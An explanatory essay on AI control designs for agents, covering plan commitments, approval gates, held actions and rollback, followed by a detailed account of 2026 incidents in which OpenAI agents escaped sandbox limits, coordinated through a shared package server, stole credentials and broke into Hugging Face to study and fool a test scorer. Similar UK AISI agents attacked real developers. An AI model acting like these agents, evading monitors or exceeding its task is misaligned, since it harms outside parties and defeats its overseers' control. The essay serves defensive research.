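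People also seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect disagreement about the work rather than concern about safety, but they at least show that people read the plans. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners and interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be watching the direction of the work instead of each command, which is reasonable as long as they can stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

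## Plans and commands fixed before the agent acts

A plan lets a reviewer make one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones, and it stays useful after the review. Once the agent has committed to a plan, an observer only has to check whether each step was in it, not whether some honest agent might take that step on some task.

A vault request is more informative when it can be compared with a plan the agent has committed to. At the company whose release jobs fetch a key from the vault, the request alone can't reveal a theft. But if a coding agent has committed to cloning the repository, reading a file, installing a package and running the tests, a vault request at step two breaks its plan.

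Write $P_i$ for the actions that the plan allows at step *i*, and $a_i$ for the action the agent takes. The first visible deviation comes at step

$$d = \min\{\,i : a_i \notin P_i\,\}$$

If the harm occurs at step *n*, the lead time is *n* − *d*, which is again one step for the stolen key. If the agent can do harm without leaving $P_i$, there is no deviation to detect.

### An approval that works once

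*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies commitments to single commands. Its design follows separation of duties, an old accounting rule under which nobody may both request a payment and approve it. A planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, which avoids the risk of two language models approving each other's requests. Jing assumes that the agent itself is trying to get around the controls, whether or not an outsider has hijacked it.

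The agent can submit a structured request instead of a shell command. The request names an operation from a fixed list, the full path of each file and the arguments, so the gate can identify exactly which file a delete request targets. A shell command can refer to the same file by a relative path, a shortened name or a variable, and a rule that searches for the protected name will miss some of these references.

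When the gate approves a script, it records a hash of the script's bytes. The executor calculates the hash again just before running the script and refuses if it has changed. Each approval also works only once. Jing added both protections after tests showed that an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace it with another and run that. The first version allowed this because it checked only the description of the request. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven replacement scripts ran.

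A swapped script is also fairly good evidence of intent, because an honest agent that wants to change an approved script can submit the new one. It might still change the file by accident, for instance if a formatting tool rewrites it after approval. Jing's benchmark doesn't estimate how often that happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) treats any check made in advance as provisional, because the approval may expire or the situation may change before the action takes effect. The system therefore has to check permission again when the action takes effect.

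Jing's 313 test cases include 117 workable attacks that disguise a forbidden command:

| Setup | Disguised attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The final drop comes from the sandbox, which is ordinary confinement. The hash check doesn't affect these figures because the attacks don't involve swapping files. It raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% in a separate set of 31 attacks on approvals.

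The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the workspace's drive.

The full system refused six of 54 ordinary jobs, or 11.1%. The gate caused none of these refusals. The sandbox let the agent write to fewer folders than the gate did, so giving both the same folder permissions might recover much of the lost work. The delay is small, since finding a fresh approval among 50,000 entries took less than a millisecond after Jing changed how the system searches its log.

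Jing also tested three language models in place of the gate, with instructions to seek approval before anything dangerous. Together they let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks. This figure overstates their failures because Jing counts a request for a person's approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. Jing applies the same rule to the gate's results.

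Each model judged 150 cases five times with its randomness setting at zero, yet its answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An agent could therefore resubmit a refused command until one attempt succeeded. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same request as long as its rules don't change.

Fixed programs have faults of their own, and Jing found four only by running the benchmark. Besides the swapped scripts and reusable approvals, a coding error made the gate reject some typed requests automatically, which looked like strictness. The log also lost 31% of its entries when eight programs wrote to it at once, until Jing added a lock. Lost entries matter because an auditor can't notice a broken commitment without a record of it.

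### Plans written before the agent reads anything

Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so text in a web page or file can redirect them. A plan-then-execute agent works out the whole sequence first, and nothing it reads later can add a step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that writes the steps and a simpler executor that carries them out, with access only to the tool each step needs. A person or a different model can check the plan before the executor starts.

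Content the agent reads can still corrupt a planned step. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. A malicious website can get phishing text into the summary, although it can't make the agent email anyone else.

Planning first also does not change a harmful goal that the planner has before the agent reads anything. Against such a model, planning first helps because a reviewer can inspect the plan and an observer can see when the agent departs from it.

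Fixing the plan doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes a complete program before it sees the live site. The program can branch and can use what it finds as data, but web content can't add new operations. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for a step-by-step agent that had the same documentation. In a separate security test, no attack on Baya succeeded, while 16.2% succeeded against the step-by-step agent. Baya's main drawback was that it was slower, averaging 327 seconds per task instead of 87. The researchers also had to describe each site's operations by hand.

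CaMeL, an earlier system that also turns the user's request into a fixed program, did much worse in tests reported in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026). It cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 0.2% but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without any defence. Nobody was available in those tests to approve a blocked action, which probably lowered the completion rate.

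Fixed plans look best on tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and benchmarks contain many of these. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the CaMeL comparison, require planning along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, and defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, were much less useful on them. Real work often requires such planning too, since a checkout page may require a login first or a service may have moved. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent held strictly to its plan can repeat the same failed call and never finish.

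### An unplanned sixth step

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in the way a program displays dates. It commits to five steps:

1. Copy the repository.
2. Read the date code and its tests.
3. Edit the date code.
4. Run the tests with the network off.
5. Submit the change for review.

At step four, the tests fail, and the agent asks to add a sixth step. In one run, it asks to install a missing time-zone package from the company's internal mirror. In another, it asks for a database key from the vault to "test against real data". Both requests depart from the plan, so the deviation alone doesn't distinguish them.

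| Question | Install the package | Fetch the database key |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a record of the problem that the agent didn't write? | yes, the test program's log names the missing package | no, only the agent's explanation |
| Would the new step solve it? | yes, the tests can run again | no, the date tests don't use the database |
| Does the step need wider access? | only the mirror, for one package | a key to live customer data |
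| Is there a smaller repair? | no | yes, invented test data |

The first request is a justified revision, so the operator can add the step, approve the new plan and go back to checking for deviations. The operator should refuse the second and look more closely at the run. Taking either step before asking is more suspicious than requesting it, because the agent had an approved way to change the plan.

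A harmful agent could also create the problem itself by editing the tests at step three so that they need the database. The log would then contain a genuine failure. The operator can check for this by running the original tests on an untouched copy. If those tests don't need the key, the agent's edit created the need for it. An honest agent can make such an edit too, so someone still has to judge whether the edit was needed to fix the bug.

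These distinctions matter because honest work often includes unplanned steps. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that all harmful runs and 40% of honest ones include an unplanned step. Then only about one in 4,000 runs with an unplanned step is harmful. Suppose instead that the alarm goes off only when an agent requests wider access with no independent record of a problem, which happens in half of harmful runs and 0.1% of honest ones. Then about one in 21 alarms is real. These rates are invented, but they show why an operator should raise the alarm over unexplained changes to a plan and let routine ones through.

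*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process for a team of agents under one planner. When a step fails, the agent picks the reason from a fixed list, such as a missing file or a refused connection. The planner sees that reason but none of the agent's own text. It can then change the plan in seven ways, which include repeating the step, giving it to another agent and inserting a new step. Completed steps stay as they are. A program checks every revised plan against the original limits, and any wider access needs the user's permission.

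They tested this on 14 tasks that all require replanning. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| System | Ordinary runs completed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, with no defence | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve, which fixes the permitted sequences in advance | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Kaer, with failure reports in the agent's own words | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer, with the fixed list | 64.3% | 92.3% |

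Kaer clearly improves on fixing the limits in advance, but it still completes less than three quarters of the work that the undefended system does. Many of the failures involve facts that the fixed list can't convey, such as where an agent found the missing data.

An agent can also use the list to lie. In one type of attack, it falsely reported that it lacked an ability, and the planner reassigned its step as the attacker wanted in 23% of trials. In another, it did none of its work and reported success, which led to an undetected wrong result in 34% of trials. Mallick and colleagues also had a language model check each output. Against attackers that always reported success, this raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 97%. They assume the planner is honest, so these figures don't apply to a planner that tries to justify a harmful revision.

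### Holding work until it passes inspection

Some steps are hard to judge until their purpose is clear from later ones. Database transactions are a useful precedent. Moving money between two accounts takes two changes, and the database keeps both provisional until it can commit them together. If either change fails, the database undoes both.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole agent tasks. The agent's file changes go into a private copy, and its messages and uploads wait in an outbox. The system records which earlier results each change or message draws on, then checks everything together before committing the files and sending the messages. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which a run commits only if it meets the task's conditions.

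For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the team's chat. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that searches for the key's exact text could miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can trace the draft back to the logs before it is sent.

In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became permanent. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late to prevent them. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, and all 45 contained harm, so they are a poor test for false alarms. On two benchmarks of ordinary work, Cordon completed about as many tasks as an agent without it. When a person approved everything, the average risky workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

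KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, holds only doubtful actions and lets the agent carry on. In their example, an agent is setting up a repository from an online guide, which tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects have such scripts, so refusing this one would disrupt honest work. KAIROS instead puts the script in a temporary copy. When the agent later saves its code, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. KAIROS blocks the connection, and a separate model discards the script because there is now evidence of its purpose.

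Holding an action increases the lead time because the harm can't happen until the system releases the action. The operator can therefore use evidence from later steps to stop an earlier one. Holding doesn't work for requests whose answers the agent needs immediately, such as loading a web page, so KAIROS has to decide whether to send those before it sees the later steps.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. When the researchers refused every doubtful action instead, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Reviewing doubtful actions clearly lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks than refusing them, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from waiting, because the strict version removes both the wait and the model that does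 the review. Hempel and colleagues know of no benchmark with attacks made up of individually legitimate steps, where waiting should help most.

KAIROS added about two milliseconds to each file or network operation and used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks. On open-ended tasks from *AgentDyn*, the agent under attack completed 37.1% with KAIROS and 55.5% without it. The success rate fell to 90% of its usual level on tasks that had to continue past one held action, and to 62% on those that had to continue past two or more. The system's release decisions also rely on the agent not disguising data to hide where it came from, which an agent with its own harmful goal might do.

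### Undoing what the agent has done

An operator who lets actions take effect immediately needs a way to reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) traces one method back to the "saga", a 1987 database design that pairs each step of a long job with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. SagaLLM prepares these actions when it builds an agent's workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps a memory of what went wrong.

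Undoing local changes can be very quick. Cordon discarded a failed step in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git failed in all 15 because it left new files behind. Like Chen and colleagues, the operator should keep the log when undoing the work, because the abandoned action may be the only sign of a harmful goal.

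Changes outside the agent's own machine are much harder to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may not be fully recoverable. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or make a leaked key secret again. It can also cause new harm, since an agent returned to a point before a payment may pay twice, a problem *ACRFence* (2026) examines. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to undo actions in only 27 of 435 works, and few of those dealt with external effects. For payments, messages and uploads, an operator should therefore rely on the outbox and treat undoing as a last resort.

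### Harm that keeps to the plan

A harmful agent can easily mimic an honest one by copying its plan and following it closely. To do harm, it must eventually depart from the plan or do the harm within one of the listed steps. Doing harm within a step is easy if the plan is vague. For example, "Investigate the failure and make any necessary changes" puts nearly every action inside $P_i$, so the agent has committed to almost nothing.

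*AutoDojo* (2026) provides the closest evidence on vagueness. It measured how often outsiders' attacks succeeded on tasks with different amounts of detail. When the user specified the task fully, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time on code-repository tasks and 15.3% on shopping tasks, whatever the defence. When the user left the action open, the rate reached 77.8% in both groups. A third group of everyday tasks did not show this pattern. The study tested users' instructions rather than agents' plans, but a reviewer could reasonably apply the same lesson to plans and send back any step that doesn't name its files, destinations and expected result.

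A precisely worded step can still have effects that its wording doesn't reveal. "Run the tests" can do anything the agent's access allows, because tests are programs. If the agent edited them at step three, approving the exact command at step four doesn't determine what the command will do. In one of Cordon's test cases, a routine-looking helper command also changed a sensitive login setting. Nothing in the request indicated this change, which became visible only because Cordon had held it in the private copy.

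The operator can reduce this risk by including the test files in the hash, running the tests without network access and holding any files the tests change. Each measure hinders some honest work, since some tests need a network and many bug fixes require new tests. To add a test, the agent would have to ask for a revision, and someone would have to read the test before approving it.

None of these measures would expose a harmful edit to the code the agent was supposed to change, such as the monitor in the Gemini tests. If the weakened code still passed its tests, the log would show five planned steps and no deviation.

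## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

OpenAI's agents had been departing from their assigned tasks for more than two months before some of them broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report dates these departures, many to the minute, so readers can calculate how much warning each one gave.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They did this to try to pass a test, and nobody had told them to do any of it.

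### A hacking test behind a shared package server

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models. OpenAI let them examine the agents' transcripts.

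The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's network that did the same job as the internal mirror in the coding agent example. But Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart all shared it.

### The signals from April to July

The first clear attempt to get past the network limits came on May 8, during a training run, when an agent doing an ordinary office task had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material for it, but failed. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added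 their own, using the server as a message board.

On May 26, agents reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights on the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning on the research network. The people on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

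The agents' heavy traffic crashed the server on July 4. Investigators then found the unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

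The breach began at 04:38 UTC on July 11, when an agent first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server. The last column of the table shows the time from each signal to that moment.

| Date | Signal | Who knew at the time, according to OpenAI | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | first file that an agent wrote to the package server | nobody mentioned | 82 days |
| May 8 | attempt to get past the network limits | nobody mentioned | 64 days |
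| May 12 | first note to other agents | nobody mentioned | 59 days |
| May 26 | internet access through the package server | an internal team, at about this time | 45 days |
| June 26 | administrator rights on the package server | nobody until July 5 | 14 days |
| June 27 | alarm about network scanning | people on call | about 14 days |
| July 5 | investigation after the crash | incident responders | 5 days |
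| July 8 | internet access after the rebuild | nobody mentioned | 3 days |
| July 10 | shared Hugging Face credentials | nobody mentioned | 19 hours |
| July 19 | alarm about unusual account activity | incident responders | none (8 days late) |

People at OpenAI saw three of these signals before the breach. They still had five days to respond after the last one, whereas the coding agent with a vault and a mirror gives only one step of warning.

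The longest lead times should be interpreted carefully, though. The agent with the spreadsheet had no plan to attack Hugging Face, and its run was unrelated to ExploitGym. Its behaviour revealed a tendency in the model, and acting on it would have meant changing the training, not just stopping a run. That could have helped, because the research model was still in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment, and that such probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the model.

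OpenAI was also slow to learn what had happened. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and announced a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The July 19 alarm concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. On July 20, nine days after the breach began, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

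By then the attack had largely faded, for reasons unrelated to any of OpenAI's alarms. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

### Why the alarms didn't stop the agents

The June 27 alarm came from a test in which agents were assigned to hack. An honest ExploitGym agent probes its target, writes attack code and looks for secrets. An agent attacking the company's network does the same things to different machines, so the two runs look alike for many steps if the observer considers only the type of action. OpenAI doesn't explain why the people on call let the evaluation continue, but this similarity probably made the scan look less alarming.

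It is only a partial excuse, because each agent had one target and its instructions allowed it to use only one flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Attacking the package server was therefore a distinguishing action even in a hacking test. The signals in May were clearer still, because the task was to fill in a spreadsheet and an honest agent had no need to attack a server.

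Many research jobs logged in to the package server with the same credential, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had made an entry. The people on call still traced the scan to ExploitGym, but the shared credential would have made it harder to find and stop individual agents. It also let agents post notes without breaking in, and on June 26 they used it to obtain administrator rights.

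When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it removed the shared credential, which had been one route to administrator rights. But the new server allowed agents to create folders without logging in, and they continued to communicate by writing messages in the folder names.

A team had seen the message board in use in late May, and the people on call had recognised it on June 27. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about it or understand its significance. They treated the crash as the result of a security flaw, fixed the flaw and restarted the evaluations two days later, but the agents still tended to look for other flaws.

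OpenAI is now writing rules about which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that nobody had settled what should happen after an alarm like the one on June 27. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post says "should have". The stronger wording is fair because the responders already knew most of the relevant facts by June 27.

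OpenAI also didn't monitor the agents' written reasoning during the evaluations in this incident, though it already did so for most internal use of coding agents and many training runs.

### The tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

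$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible. But Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's creators as estimating that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these tasks has no honest way to succeed. If it also treats giving up as failure, it is in the same position as the agent in the earlier payoff example that took a risky open route because doing nothing had a bad payoff.

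Time probably mattered too. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. An agent stops once it solves its task but keeps looking around if it can't.

Operators can let an agent report that a task is broken and reward it when the report is right, as OpenAI now does in training. Agents may then give up on difficult tasks they could have solved, which would spoil a test of their abilities. Operators can also include a few impossible tasks in a well-isolated environment. These would show how a model behaves when honest work fails, before it encounters a broken task somewhere less secure.

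### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents' motive would have been difficult to guess from their actions. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped that Hugging Face held useful information. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 appeared to want information about the scorer or access to it,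 and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Goal recognition design requires a designer to list possible harmful goals in advance. That list might have included stealing answers, but probably not breaking into another company to study a check that didn't exist.

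The agents made little effort to hide any of this from people. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, then concluded, "We should continue." Others refused to join. The early signals therefore didn't come from clever traps, and this incident doesn't show how well any of the designs would work against an agent trying to hide its goal from its operator.

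Agents tried to deceive the scorer, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read different records from the ones the reviewers received. If both read the same records, a monitor that reads only commands and their results could miss an attack.

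No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A simple reporting channel might have given OpenAI another early signal. If each agent that found the board had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from the first 53 would be

$$1 - 0.99^{53} \approx 41\%$$

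With all 1,200 agents, a report would be almost certain. These figures assume that agents decide independently, which is optimistic for copies of the same model that read one another's messages.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading for their review to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and caught it making mistakes. They also agreed with OpenAI not to assess the company's safeguards or response, so the review does not independently check OpenAI's claims about either.

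### What the design tools might have changed

All of these suggestions benefit from hindsight, because it is easy to think of a way to block the agents' route once that route is known.

Because OpenAI provided a package mirror, any outside connection should have been suspicious, but agents used the mirror to connect for them. From the sandbox, this looked like more traffic to the package server, which every honest agent also used. A mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection would have prevented this.

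The message board was harder to prevent. Agents could post messages with the same access they needed to install packages, and even requests for pages that didn't exist could leave readable names in the server's storage. Giving each run its own copy of the mirror would have removed the shared space, but it would have taken more machines and storage. A sealed mirror would also block more legitimate work. The agent with the spreadsheet attacked the server because it couldn't get its files, so agents in a tighter environment need tasks they can complete inside it.

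Better logging could have helped without taking anything away from the agents. If OpenAI had checked every address that the package server contacted, the first successful request on May 26 would have stood out. On July 6, a few hours after the rebuild and more than four days before the breach, the server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. An alert about any of these blocked attempts would have warned OpenAI that the agents were still trying to get out.

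Task-based permissions suit this test unusually well because each task has a known target. A separate credential for each run, valid only for downloading packages, would have identified any agent that tried to use it for something else. An agent could also commit in advance to attacking only its assigned target, even though nobody can plan an exploit step by step. Either measure would have made the first attack on the package server a clear violation, even to someone who expected to see hacking, though it would not have reliably contained these agents, which found unknown flaws in the software around them.

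Decoys might have worked well because the agents actively searched for credentials, tested the ones they found and shared those that worked. A fake Hugging Face key on the package server or a fake file describing the scorer would have been attractive to them. The decoys would have to sit outside the assigned targets, because honest agents also look for secrets inside those targets. If an agent had posted a fake key on the message board, hundreds of others could have tried it and set off the alarm, but an agent that recognised the key as fake could also have warned them all.

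OpenAI could also have restarted the evaluations in stages. Starting on July 7, it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. If it had first run a few hundred and then checked the package server, it might have found the new internet route and message board before there were enough agents for a large attack. That first batch would have needed unsolved tasks and long time limits, or the agents might have behaved well.

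### OpenAI's estimates and changes

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have sent an urgent alert to its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't report how often the monitor would flag an honest run. An alert also might not have stopped the evaluation, since OpenAI had already let it continue after an earlier alarm.

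OpenAI gives a less precise estimate for automatic review, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

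OpenAI adds that the filters it uses to block dangerous hacking would have flagged ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is much weaker evidence of early detection, because those filters would presumably flag honest answers too, and so couldn't distinguish the agents that attack the wrong machine.

But false alarms were less of a problem here than in ordinary use, because misbehaviour was so common. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. At that rate, about 85% of the alerts from the first section's sensitive alarm would be correct, instead of less than 1%. Even with 60,000 agents, about 65% would be correct. An operator can therefore use more sensitive alarms in a risky evaluation than in everyday coding work.

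OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June 27, when the evaluation continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it.

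These agents can do a good deal in an hour. On July 11, they posted Hugging Face's secrets to the message board 26 minutes after first obtaining some. They didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the breach began. If people had responded an hour after an alert at the first theft, they would have been too late to keep the secrets off the board, but in time to prevent most of the damage. OpenAI is working on systems that stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

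OpenAI is also adding "deception-based tripwires", meaning decoys, and automated tests of whether its controls still work. High-risk agents now run in more isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. The planned escalation rules cover attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which were the warning signs seen on May 8 and May 12. OpenAI paused some training to make these changes, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

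### The UK incident later that month

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident days after OpenAI disclosed its own. Agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. In those ten runs, UK AISI counted 19 separate actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out to go online, and going online didn't distinguish a harmful run from an honest one. As at OpenAI, agents left messages for others working on the same challenge. One published instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

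The misconduct began on July 25, but nobody noticed until the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The institute was not monitoring the evaluation itself. Before the alarm, the agent had submitted malicious code to a public project, and a human maintainer prevented harm by refusing to accept it.

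Once the alarm went off, staff responded much faster than OpenAI had. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The decision was probably easier than the one on June 27, because they quickly found an attack on an outside project, while OpenAI's responders were looking at activity inside their own network.

One agent concluded from the evidence that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI more cautiously describes its evidence on the agents' beliefs as mixed.
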